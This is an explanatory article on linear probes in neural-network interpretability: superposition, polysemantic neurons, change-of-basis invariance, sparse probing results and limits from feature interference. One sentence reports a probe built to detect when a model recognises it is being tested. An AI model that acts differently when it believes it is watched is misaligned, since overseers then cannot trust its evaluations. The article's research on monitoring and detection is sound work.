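# Linear Probing as an Interpretability Method Insensitive to Polysemantic Neurons

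## Neurons, features, directions and linear probes

A linear probe can find a property inside a neural network even when no single neuron represents it. The probe multiplies the output of each neuron in one part of the network by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether a sentence is in French. Researchers fit the weights to examples, perhaps a few thousand sentences labelled as French or not French. Because the sum includes all of these neurons, the probe can use evidence for French that is scattered across hundreds of them, even though each may also respond to other things.

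Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. A linear probe avoids this problem, but it still depends on other conditions, and its success shows less about the network than people often assume.

### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, h, and each entry is the value of one neuron. The activation vector of a layer with 4,096 neurons can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions.

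Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately. Each part reads these vectors and adds its output back to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and probes of language models often read from it.

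The coordinates of the residual stream are not, strictly speaking, neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reserves "neuron" for a coordinate that the architecture singles out, typically by applying a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. The architecture does not single out coordinates in word embeddings or the residual stream. One could apply a random invertible linear map to these vectors and undo it in the next set of weights, and the model would behave exactly as before, even though every coordinate would mean something different. So there is no reason to expect any one coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything in particular. In looser usage, "neuron" covers both kinds of coordinate.

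### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is a question or how positive its sentiment is. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function from texts to numbers. By this definition, a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of both cats and cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes a real case that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, a neuron in a vision network that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Monosemantic neurons also exist, especially in the early layers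 of vision networks, but Elhage and colleagues found them rare in large language models.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores more than n features must let some of their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in small networks trained to squeeze 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then rebuild them. A purely linear network kept only the five most important features. A network with a non-linear function at the output also kept five when every feature was always present. As features became sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. Overlap causes little error when two features rarely occur together.

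If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are only as many features as neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, "is in French" on neuron 1 and "mentions a dog" on neuron 2. If we rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, French adds 0.71 to both neurons, while a dog subtracts 0.71 from neuron 1 and adds 0.71 to neuron 2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The sum 0.71 × (neuron 1) + 0.71 × (neuron 2) is a linear probe that recovers the French value without interference from the dog feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this kind of rotation to argue that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system, while superposition depends on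 the angles between feature directions. They therefore follow a definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that doesn't refer to neurons. It requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover their values to a stated accuracy.

Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Training starts from random weights, so each feature happens to correlate best with some neuron, and two unrelated features may start out with the same one. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, there are 499,500 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a best neuron, so about 50 pairs should share one even though neurons outnumber features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, shows by theory and experiment that training can then strengthen this overlap instead of removing it, which the paper calls incidental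 polysemanticity.

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained language model. They also give a reason to distrust neuron labels in general, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the inputs most strongly activating a random direction form a coherent-looking pattern about as often as those most strongly activating a real neuron.

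### The linear representation hypothesis

Talk of feature directions presupposes something about how networks store features. The linear representation hypothesis makes the presupposition explicit. For m features and an input x,

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)a₁ + f₂(x)a₂ + … + fₘ(x)aₘ

Here fᵢ(x) is a number, the value of feature i on input x, and aᵢ is its feature direction, a fixed vector that the network adds to the activation in proportion to fᵢ(x). The activation for a French text that mentions a dog would be close to the sum of the French direction, the dog direction and the directions for whatever else the text contains. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the map from feature values to activation has to be linear.

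One argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a more complicated encoding. Further evidence comes from interventions, experiments in which researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe how the output changes. Intervening by adding a multiple of a chosen direction is called steering. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge.

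*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that they often mean different things by it. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that networks store all their features as directions, and the weak version that they store some of them that way. There is evidence that some models store sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude of a place linearly. But days of the week appear to lie on a circle, and one family of recurrent networks encodes a token's position in concentric layers. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that the link between a country and its capital was linear but the link between a company and its chief executive was not, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in the training text.

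Some of the counterexamples are open to dispute. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that an ordered circle of months can arise when a network compresses features that are each perfectly linear. It also found features that seem to encode a coordinate along a direction and do not add and scale as the formula requires. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful, which seems about right. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that the weak version hardly counts as a hypothesis, since no counterexample could refute it. They would test the claim for one named feature at a time, in one model, at one layer and on one dataset. A probe may therefore succeed on "is in French" and fail on another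 property, so each property has to be tested separately.

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is some vector, the probe direction, whose inner product with the activation (multiply entry by entry, then add) returns the feature's value to within a small error. A feature direction describes how the network writes a feature, while a probe direction describes how an observer reads it. The two coincide in the rotated example above, but they need not in general. Interference is the contribution of other features to the reading.

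### Fitting and testing a probe

For a layer with n neurons, a linear probe computes a score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the neurons' values, the weights w₁ to wₙ form the probe direction, and b is a constant that shifts the score. For a yes-or-no feature the simplest rule is to predict "yes" when s is above zero. Fitting the probe leaves the network itself untouched.

Researchers usually obtain the weights by logistic regression, ridge regression or a difference of class means. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and picks the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. This optimisation problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Ridge regression suits a property with a numerical value, such as the latitude of a city. It minimises the squared error of the prediction plus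 a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights from becoming very large when neurons carry nearly the same information.

The difference of class means is computed without optimisation, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version in which a model with three neurons produces an average activation of [0.8, 0, 0.35] when it processes text about cats, and this becomes the cat direction. Subtracting the average for text without cats removes whatever all text has in common. The method misses any property that changes only the spread of the activations and not their average.

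A probe's score on the examples used to fit it means little. A probe on n neurons can fit any labels on up to n + 1 examples in general position, so a probe on 4,096 neurons can fit 1,000 random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore test the probe on labelled examples held out from fitting. A feature is linearly decodable to a stated accuracy if a linear probe predicts it that accurately on held-out examples.

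Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common each class is. A widely used alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If three French sentences score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 and two English ones score 0.6 and −1.0, the French sentence scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can make a probe for something rare look better than it is. A probe that catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 1% of the rest can have an AUROC well above 0.95, but if one text in a thousand is positive, it raises about eleven false alarms for every hit.

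### Where probes came from

Neuroscientists were decoding information from populations of brain cells before anyone probed an artificial network. A 2014 study of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, *Comparison of Classifiers for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information*, contains the reasoning behind probes: if a classifier predicts a variable better than chance, the population carries reliable information about it, whether or not the individual cells do. A year later, for *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, researchers trained linear classifiers on cells in a visual area of the brain to predict which object a monkey saw and from what angle. They warned that the angle could probably be decoded as a side effect of objects generally being wider in profile than at an oblique angle. The same caution applies to probes of language models. Neuroscientists call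 a cell's response to several things mixed selectivity, and Shi and colleagues cite 2013 work in which non-linear mixing made a population easier for a linear classifier to read.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first probing studies of artificial networks to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with sentence vectors and the hidden states of translation systems. Part of the motive was to find out how much grammar these systems had learned without having it built in explicitly, as it was in older systems.

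In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to vision networks. They introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, to predict the class of the image. The probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. Alain and Bengio explained that deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes, which contain more information but would not let a person recognize the danger in time.

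Probing has since become routine, and developers now use it to test their models. In 2026 Anthropic built a probe for signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised a situation as a test. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe detected these signs between 8% and 17% of the time.

### Mechanistic methods

A probe shows what information a layer contains, while a mechanistic method aims to find the components and steps by which the network computes its output. One tool for finding components is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one feature. Circuit analysis looks for the steps by tracing which components pass information to which others during a task, and checks the result by removing or altering components. Marks and colleagues combined the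 two, using autoencoder units as the parts of a circuit to explain how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. According to Shi and colleagues, about 100 such units accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 ordinary neurons were needed to account for half of it.

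## Why polysemantic neurons do not stop a linear probe

The argument for probing a layer of polysemantic neurons has four premises.

1. The network stores the feature along a fixed direction.
2. A weighted sum of neurons can read any direction, whatever angle it makes with the neuron axes.
3. The other features active on the same input add little to that sum.
4. Fitting the weights on labelled examples yields a probe that responds to the feature itself and not to something that accompanies it.

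If all four premises are true, the probe recovers the feature even when every neuron in the layer also responds to dozens of other things. Only premise 2 deals with polysemanticity, and it is a theorem of linear algebra with a short proof. The other three are claims about a particular network and set of examples, and each could be challenged.

A formula shows where each premise enters. Shi and colleagues split the output of a linear readout into signal, interference and a remainder. In the notation of the linear representation hypothesis, with w·a for an inner product and feature 1 as the target, the probe's score is

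s = f₁(w·a₁) + [f₂(w·a₂) + f₃(w·a₃) + …] + w·r + b

where r is the part of the activation that the feature directions leave unexplained. The term f₁(w·a₁) is the signal, and it takes this form only if the network stores the feature along one direction, which the days of the week, for example, seem to violate. The bracket is the interference, which can drown the signal when many other features are active. The fit supplies w, and if every French text in the training set happens to be a recipe, it may supply weights that respond to food. No neuron appears in the formula on its own. The neurons enter only through inner products, and these stay the same when the neuron axes change.

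### The proof

Take an activation vector h and a probe with weights w and constant b. Now describe the same layer in different coordinates by replacing h with h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old neurons, so a feature that sat on one neuron may now spread over all of them. Replace the weights with w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. Then

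w′·h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh = w·h

and with the same constant b the score is identical on every input.

For example, let h = (2, 1) and let the probe read only the first neuron, so w = (1, 0) and the score is 2. If A adds neuron 2 to neuron 1, the new vector is h′ = (3, 1), and its first coordinate mixes two quantities. The formula gives w′ = (1, −1), so the score is 3 − 1 = 2, as before.

Conversely, a probe on Ah with any weights w′ gives the same scores as a probe on h with weights w = Aᵀw′. Linear probes on h and on Ah can therefore produce exactly the same scores, so the best accuracy, best AUROC and lowest logistic loss they can reach are the same. Polysemanticity can differ between h and Ah, because it depends on what a single coordinate responds to, and A can change every coordinate.

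In the rotated layer with two neurons, the feature directions are (1, 1)/√2 for "is in French" and (−1, 1)/√2 for "mentions a dog". Both neurons therefore respond to both features, but their sum divided by √2 equals the French value exactly. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Neuron 1 has the same value for a French text with a dog as for an English text without one, so its AUROC for detecting French is 0.875 (counting ties as half). Neuron 2 also has an AUROC of 0.875, while the weighted sum has an AUROC of 1.

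Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) ran a version of this experiment on a real network in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They used images labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the image regions where the unit was most active overlapped enough with the regions that contained the concept. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

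The rotation destroyed no information. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower part of the network and retrained the upper layers, once with the rotation and once without it. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. These upper layers are more powerful than a linear probe, but they begin with weighted sums of the units, and the weights can compensate for the rotation just as w′ does in the proof.

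The 80% drop also shows that the neuron axes in that layer were special, since interpretable units would otherwise have been about as common after the rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the test on two later vision architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate. Where there was no such function, rotation did not reduce the number, and in ConvNeXt the number rose. This fits the distinction that Elhage and colleagues drew between neurons and arbitrary coordinates. The choice of axes can matter a great deal when inspecting neurons one at a time, but it does not limit what a linear probe can read.

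### One neuron against 4,096

Showing how large the advantage can be takes more than two neurons. Consider a layer with 4,096 neurons in which every feature direction is a random vector of length 1. The squares of its entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. On some input, the target feature and 100 other features all have value 1. The 100 others come from a large pool and differ from input to input.

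A single neuron receives about 1/64 from the target feature and about 1/64, with a random sign, from each of the other 100 features. The random signs mostly cancel, so the 100 contributions add up to a typical size of √100 × 1/64 = 10/64, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1.

A probe can instead use the target's own feature direction as its weights, w = a₁. The signal is then a₁·a₁ = 1. The inner product of two random unit vectors in this space has a typical size of 1/64, so the interference from 100 features is 10/64, the same as for the single neuron. The signal-to-noise ratio is 64/10 = 6.4.

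The factor of 64 is √4096. The target leaves a small trace in every neuron, and the probe weights each neuron by the size and sign of that trace, so the target's 4,096 contributions to the sum all have the same sign. Their total grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The interference terms have random signs, so their total grows in proportion to the square root of that number, and the ratio of target to interference therefore also grows as the square root. Averaging many noisy measurements improves an estimate for the same reason. In general, with n neurons and k other active features, this ratio is 1/√k for a typical neuron and √(n/k) for the probe.

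Under the same assumptions, we can compute the ratio for a probe that reads only the neurons where the target's trace is largest. The AUROC column measures how well the probe separates inputs that contain the target from inputs that do not, with 100 other features active in both cases.

| Neurons read | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, typical | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1, the best | 0.4 | 0.61 |
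| 10 best | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 41 best (1%) | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 410 best (10%) | 4.2 | 0.999 |
| all 4,096 | 6.4 | above 0.9999 |

The best neuron out of 4,096 is barely useful, while a probe on all of them with a threshold of 0.5 makes about seven errors in 10,000 inputs. The ratio of 6.4 would shrink if more than 100 other features were active. The calculation also assumes random feature directions, which is pessimistic about single neurons because real networks often align features with a few neurons much more closely than chance would.

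### Fits that depend on the neuron axes

The proof concerns which scores a probe's weights can produce. A fitting procedure picks one set of weights, and some procedures do not pick the equivalent weights after a change of coordinates.

Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same scores in every basis if the best fit is unique, because its loss depends only on the scores. An L2 penalty, the kind that ridge regression uses, also depends on the length of the weight vector w. If a change of basis multiplies the activations by a matrix A, multiplying w by the inverse transpose of A keeps the scores the same. For a rotation, the inverse transpose of A is A itself, so the new weights are Aw, which have the same length as w and therefore the same penalty. Ng (2004) used this argument in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* to prove that logistic regression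 with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions after any rotation of its inputs. An A that stretches some directions more than others does change the fit, because it changes how large the weights must be to read each direction. A probe that uses the difference of class means also gives the same scores after a rotation, but generally not after a stretch.

Some common choices break even the invariance under rotation. One is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their L1 penalties are 1 and about 1.41. With 4,096 neurons, a probe of length 1 has a penalty of about 51 if it reads a random direction and 1 if it reads a single neuron. The fit therefore favours directions close to the neuron axes, and often sets most weights to exactly zero. A cap on the number of neurons that a probe may use has the same effect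 by design.

Rescaling each neuron to the same variance before a penalised fit makes the fit depend on how features are spread across neurons, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the French feature has a standard deviation of 3 and the dog feature 1. If each sits on its own neuron, rescaling makes them equal, and an L2 penalty treats them alike. If the layer is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons have a variance of 5, and rescaling shrinks them by the same factor. The French direction still varies three times as much as the dog direction, so a probe can read French with smaller weights and a smaller penalty. Without a penalty, rescaling would make no difference, because it is another invertible A.

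These choices can be reasonable, because a rotationally invariant method can need many more labelled examples. Ng proved that for any such method there is a learning problem in which the label depends on a single input, but the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of inputs. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 1,000 neurons to 4,096 would therefore roughly quadruple the examples needed in the first case and raise them by about 20% in the second. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 fit still had a low error with 1,000 inputs, while the error of the L2 fit rapidly approached chance (50%) as inputs were added.

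Ng's theorem covers the worst case, and a feature in a real layer may be easier to find. But the theorem implies that a probe's insensitivity to polysemanticity helps most when a feature is spread across many neurons. If the feature is on one neuron and labels are scarce, a method that favours single neurons will find it from fewer examples.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used this dependence on axes to measure how widely each feature spreads across a layer. They fitted probes that could use at most k neurons, and varied k. If one neuron is enough for an accurate probe, that neuron tracks the feature closely on the labelled examples. If accuracy rises as k grows, the evidence is spread across several neurons.

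Finding the best k neurons is hard because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 11 billion sets of three alone. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that can prove it has found the best subset of those neurons. For larger k, they repeatedly refitted the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. In both cases they fitted a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons and tested it on held-out data.

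They applied this to seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and probed for more than 100 properties. These included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people such as their occupation. The probes read neuron activations immediately after the non-linear function, where there is reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

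Compound words are the clearest case of a probe working on polysemantic neurons. "Social security" is two tokens with a joint meaning that neither has alone. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such compounds and looked for neurons that responded to the two words together but not to either word without the other. They found many that separated the labelled examples almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

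Three neurons in one layer all responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations was nearly always higher for "social security" than for any other observed combination of tokens, because the unrelated phrases that activate one of the neurons mostly don't activate the others.

A probe on three neurons would do badly in the random layer described above, where even ten neurons give an AUROC of only 0.77. The difference probably comes from the kind of feature. A text can contain only one two-word phrase at any one token, so the phrases never occur together and there is little interference to average away. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes phrases well suited to superposition. Shi and colleagues add that the result does not establish that the layer stores more features than it has neurons, which the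 study did not try to show. Each of the three neurons may also detect some simpler property, with the phrase being the combination of all three. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe would then do poorly on one neuron and well on all three, without any superposition.

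In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to track the general context of a text. One was active on French, and another was active on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. To test whether the French neurons mattered, Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron's value to 0 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The loss on other text was almost unchanged. The small effect in the large model means that a neuron can detect French very well even when the model depends on it very little.

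They avoided claiming that these neurons respond to nothing else. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (which combines the share of titles caught and the share of detections that are correct) above 0.95 on the labelled set. But over a large body of text, titles made up less than half of its activity, and most of the rest was section headings. The labelled set contained too few headings to reveal this.

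### Later tests of sparse probing

Later work has strengthened this last warning. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) extended the compound-word test to 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. They compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer of neurons using a few active units at a time. The neurons reached a mean AUROC of 0.988, but almost none of the passages that activated each selected neuron most strongly contained the phrase it was supposed to detect. For the transcoder units, 75.6% of these passages contained the phrase.

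Neurons can separate labelled examples well and still almost all fail this check. A phrase is so rare that a neuron can respond to hundreds of other things and still score higher on the phrase than on almost any random passage. A good sparse probe therefore does not show that the neuron represents the phrase. In a newer Gemma model with a different architecture and about 92,000 neurons per layer, the strongest example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Having more neurons seems to allow for more dedicated ones.

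Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested broader properties, using the 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which sparse autoencoders had failed to beat ordinary logistic regression. Neurons matched or beat transcoder units on these tasks in every model tested.

Naming the neurons that a sparse probe selects has a further problem. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a handful of neurons signal when a language model is making up an answer. They fitted a separate probe with an L1 penalty to all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B for each of three sets of questions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on general web questions, and none used more than ten neurons.

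The L1 probe's selection of neurons was close to arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe left out. Refitting on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped. When Cavus and colleagues used an L2 penalty instead and took the neurons with the largest weights, between zero and a quarter of the original neurons reappeared. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty keeps one or two and drops the others, and which ones it keeps depends on small changes in the data.

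When they set the selected neurons to zero, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Setting randomly chosen neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop seems specific to the selected neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had already warned that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that duplicate one another. A dense probe with an L2 penalty spreads its weight over the duplicates, which makes its output more stable, but its largest weights are no better at identifying the neurons that matter.

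In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested dense probes on several known concepts at once. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fitted one probe for each value of each concept in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and close to chance on the others. Individual coordinates of the same activation vectors separated the concepts much less well. The four premises predict this result for features that are stored linearly and vary independently. The probes began to degrade when the correlation between two concepts in the training data rose above about 0.5, because the data then provides less evidence for telling them apart. Mueller and colleagues also fitted sparse probes to the units of sparse autoencoders. These probes needed about ten units per concept before their performance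 levelled off, so each concept was spread over several units even though each unit is meant to represent one feature.

Two results from 2026 suggest that single neurons are more useful units of analysis than the usual account of polysemanticity implies. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on Llama 3.1 8B and accounted for nearly all of the behaviour with about 200. They used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, and they read the neurons directly after the non-linear function. Earlier work had used the layer's output, in which a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The second change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that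 in the later layers of most of the models they studied, about half or more of the activity in transcoders came from units that closely copied a single neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder unit's, and the polysemanticity showed up mainly in its weaker ones.

The change-of-basis proof requires an invertible matrix, so it does not fully cover the comparison between neurons and layer outputs in Arora and colleagues' experiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix between them turns 14,336 neuron values into 4,096 output values, so it has no inverse. Any probe on the output can be rewritten as a probe on the neurons, but the reverse is not always possible, so some properties may be readable from the neurons but not from the output.

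## When other active features interfere with a probe

Premise 3 is that the other features active on an input add little to the probe's score. Whether this is true depends on how many features are active at once, how much their directions overlap with the probe direction, and how researchers measure the probe's success.

For a probe that targets feature 1, the interference is the sum f₂(w·a₂) + f₃(w·a₃) + …, where each term is another feature's value times its overlap with the probe direction. Rescaling the weights so that w·a₁ = 1 makes the signal, f₁(w·a₁), equal to the target feature's value. Another feature adds nothing if it is absent from the input or if its direction is at a right angle to w. Otherwise, it raises the reading if its overlap is positive and lowers it if its overlap is negative.

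Suppose a probe for "is in French" has an overlap of 1 with that feature, 0.1 with "mentions a dog" and −0.3 with "is a recipe", and each feature is 0 or 1. A French recipe scores 0.7 and an English text about a dog scores 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. If the overlap with "is a recipe" were −0.6, a French recipe would score 0.4 and the probe would misclassify it as not French.

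When there are no more features than neurons, a probe can usually avoid interference entirely. If a₁ is not a weighted sum of the other feature directions, some w is orthogonal to all of them but not to a₁. In superposition, where features outnumber neurons, such a w cannot exist for every feature. An activation can then be an exact weighted sum of feature directions (linear representation) even though no weighted sum of neurons recovers a given feature's value (linear accessibility).

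### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example comes from Shi and colleagues. One number stores two features:

h = f₁ − f₂

Two features are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The representation h is exactly linear, with feature directions +1 and −1. With p = 0.05, h is 0 on 90.5% of inputs, 1 on 4.75% and −1 on 4.75%.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + 0.5h, which has an R² of 0.5. R² is the share of a feature's variance that an estimate accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Half of the variance of h comes from f₂, and any weight on h scales the contributions of f₁ and f₂ by the same factor. The R² is therefore 0.5 for every p, however rare the features are.

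A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does much better. ReLU(h) equals f₁ unless both features are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95.

h ranks inputs almost perfectly, even though a linear probe looks poor by this standard. When f₁ is active, h is 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. When f₁ is absent, h is 0 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest. The AUROC is 1 − p(1 − p)/2, or about 0.98.

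| Readout | R² for f₁ | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear estimate | 0.50 | 0.976 | 99.75% |
| ReLU(h) | 0.95 | 0.975 | 99.75% |

The ReLU even has a slightly lower AUROC, because it gives h = 0 and h = −1 the same output. Applying an increasing function to a score never reverses the order of two inputs, so it cannot improve the ranking.

The two measures give different results on inputs where only f₂ is active. The linear estimate there is −0.45 and the true value is 0, which is a large error under R². The same interference is harmless for detection, since it pushes a negative example further below the threshold. An R² of 0.5 is therefore a concern when a researcher wants to measure how strongly a feature is present, but not when they only want to detect whether it is present.

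AUROC and accuracy do not reveal that the threshold detector misses f₁ on every input where f₂ is also active. For example, if f₁ is "is in French" and f₂ is "mentions a dog", the detector finds 95% of French texts but none of those that mention a dog.

Rarity is what makes detection work here. With p = 0.5 the AUROC falls to 0.875 and the ReLU's R² falls to 0.

### Three features in a plane

Now put three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to one another. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Using a₁ as the probe direction gives

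s = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2

| Active features | Score | Score above 1/4? | Feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 or 3 alone | −1/2 | no | no |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | no | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | no | yes |

A threshold of 1/4 detects feature 1 correctly in seven of the eight on/off patterns. It fails only when all three features are active. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as when none are active, and no decoder can tell the two patterns apart. If each feature is active independently on 5% of inputs, all three are active together on about one input in 8,000.

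The detector also relies on each feature being either fully on or off. If features can take intermediate values, an input with f₁ = 0.4 and f₂ = 1 scores −0.1, so the probe misses feature 1 even though only two features are active.

The best linear estimate of f₁ has an R² of 2/3 in this example. This follows from a general limit that Shi and colleagues derive. If m independent features have equal variance and share n dimensions, any linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least (m − n) times that variance. The average R² therefore cannot exceed n/m, which is 1/2 for two features in one dimension and 2/3 for three in two dimensions.

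This limit is severe in a large layer. With a million such features in 4,096 dimensions, the average R² is at most 0.004. If each input activates about 100 of them along random directions, the calculation used earlier to compare a probe with a single neuron gives an AUROC above 0.9999 for a typical feature. R² is low because a feature active on one input in 10,000 has so little variance that even a small amount of interference exceeds it. AUROC is high because the few inputs that contain the feature still score well above almost all the others. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe on this layer would still produce about seven false positives for every true positive, because inputs without the feature are so much more common.

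### How many dimensions a guarantee needs

Garg and colleagues worked out how interference limits a layer in general. They considered m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero on any input, and asked how many dimensions n a layer needs so that every feature has a linear probe with error below ε on every possible input. Their theorems assume the best possible choice of feature and probe directions, but the error bound must hold for every combination of k features, however unlikely.

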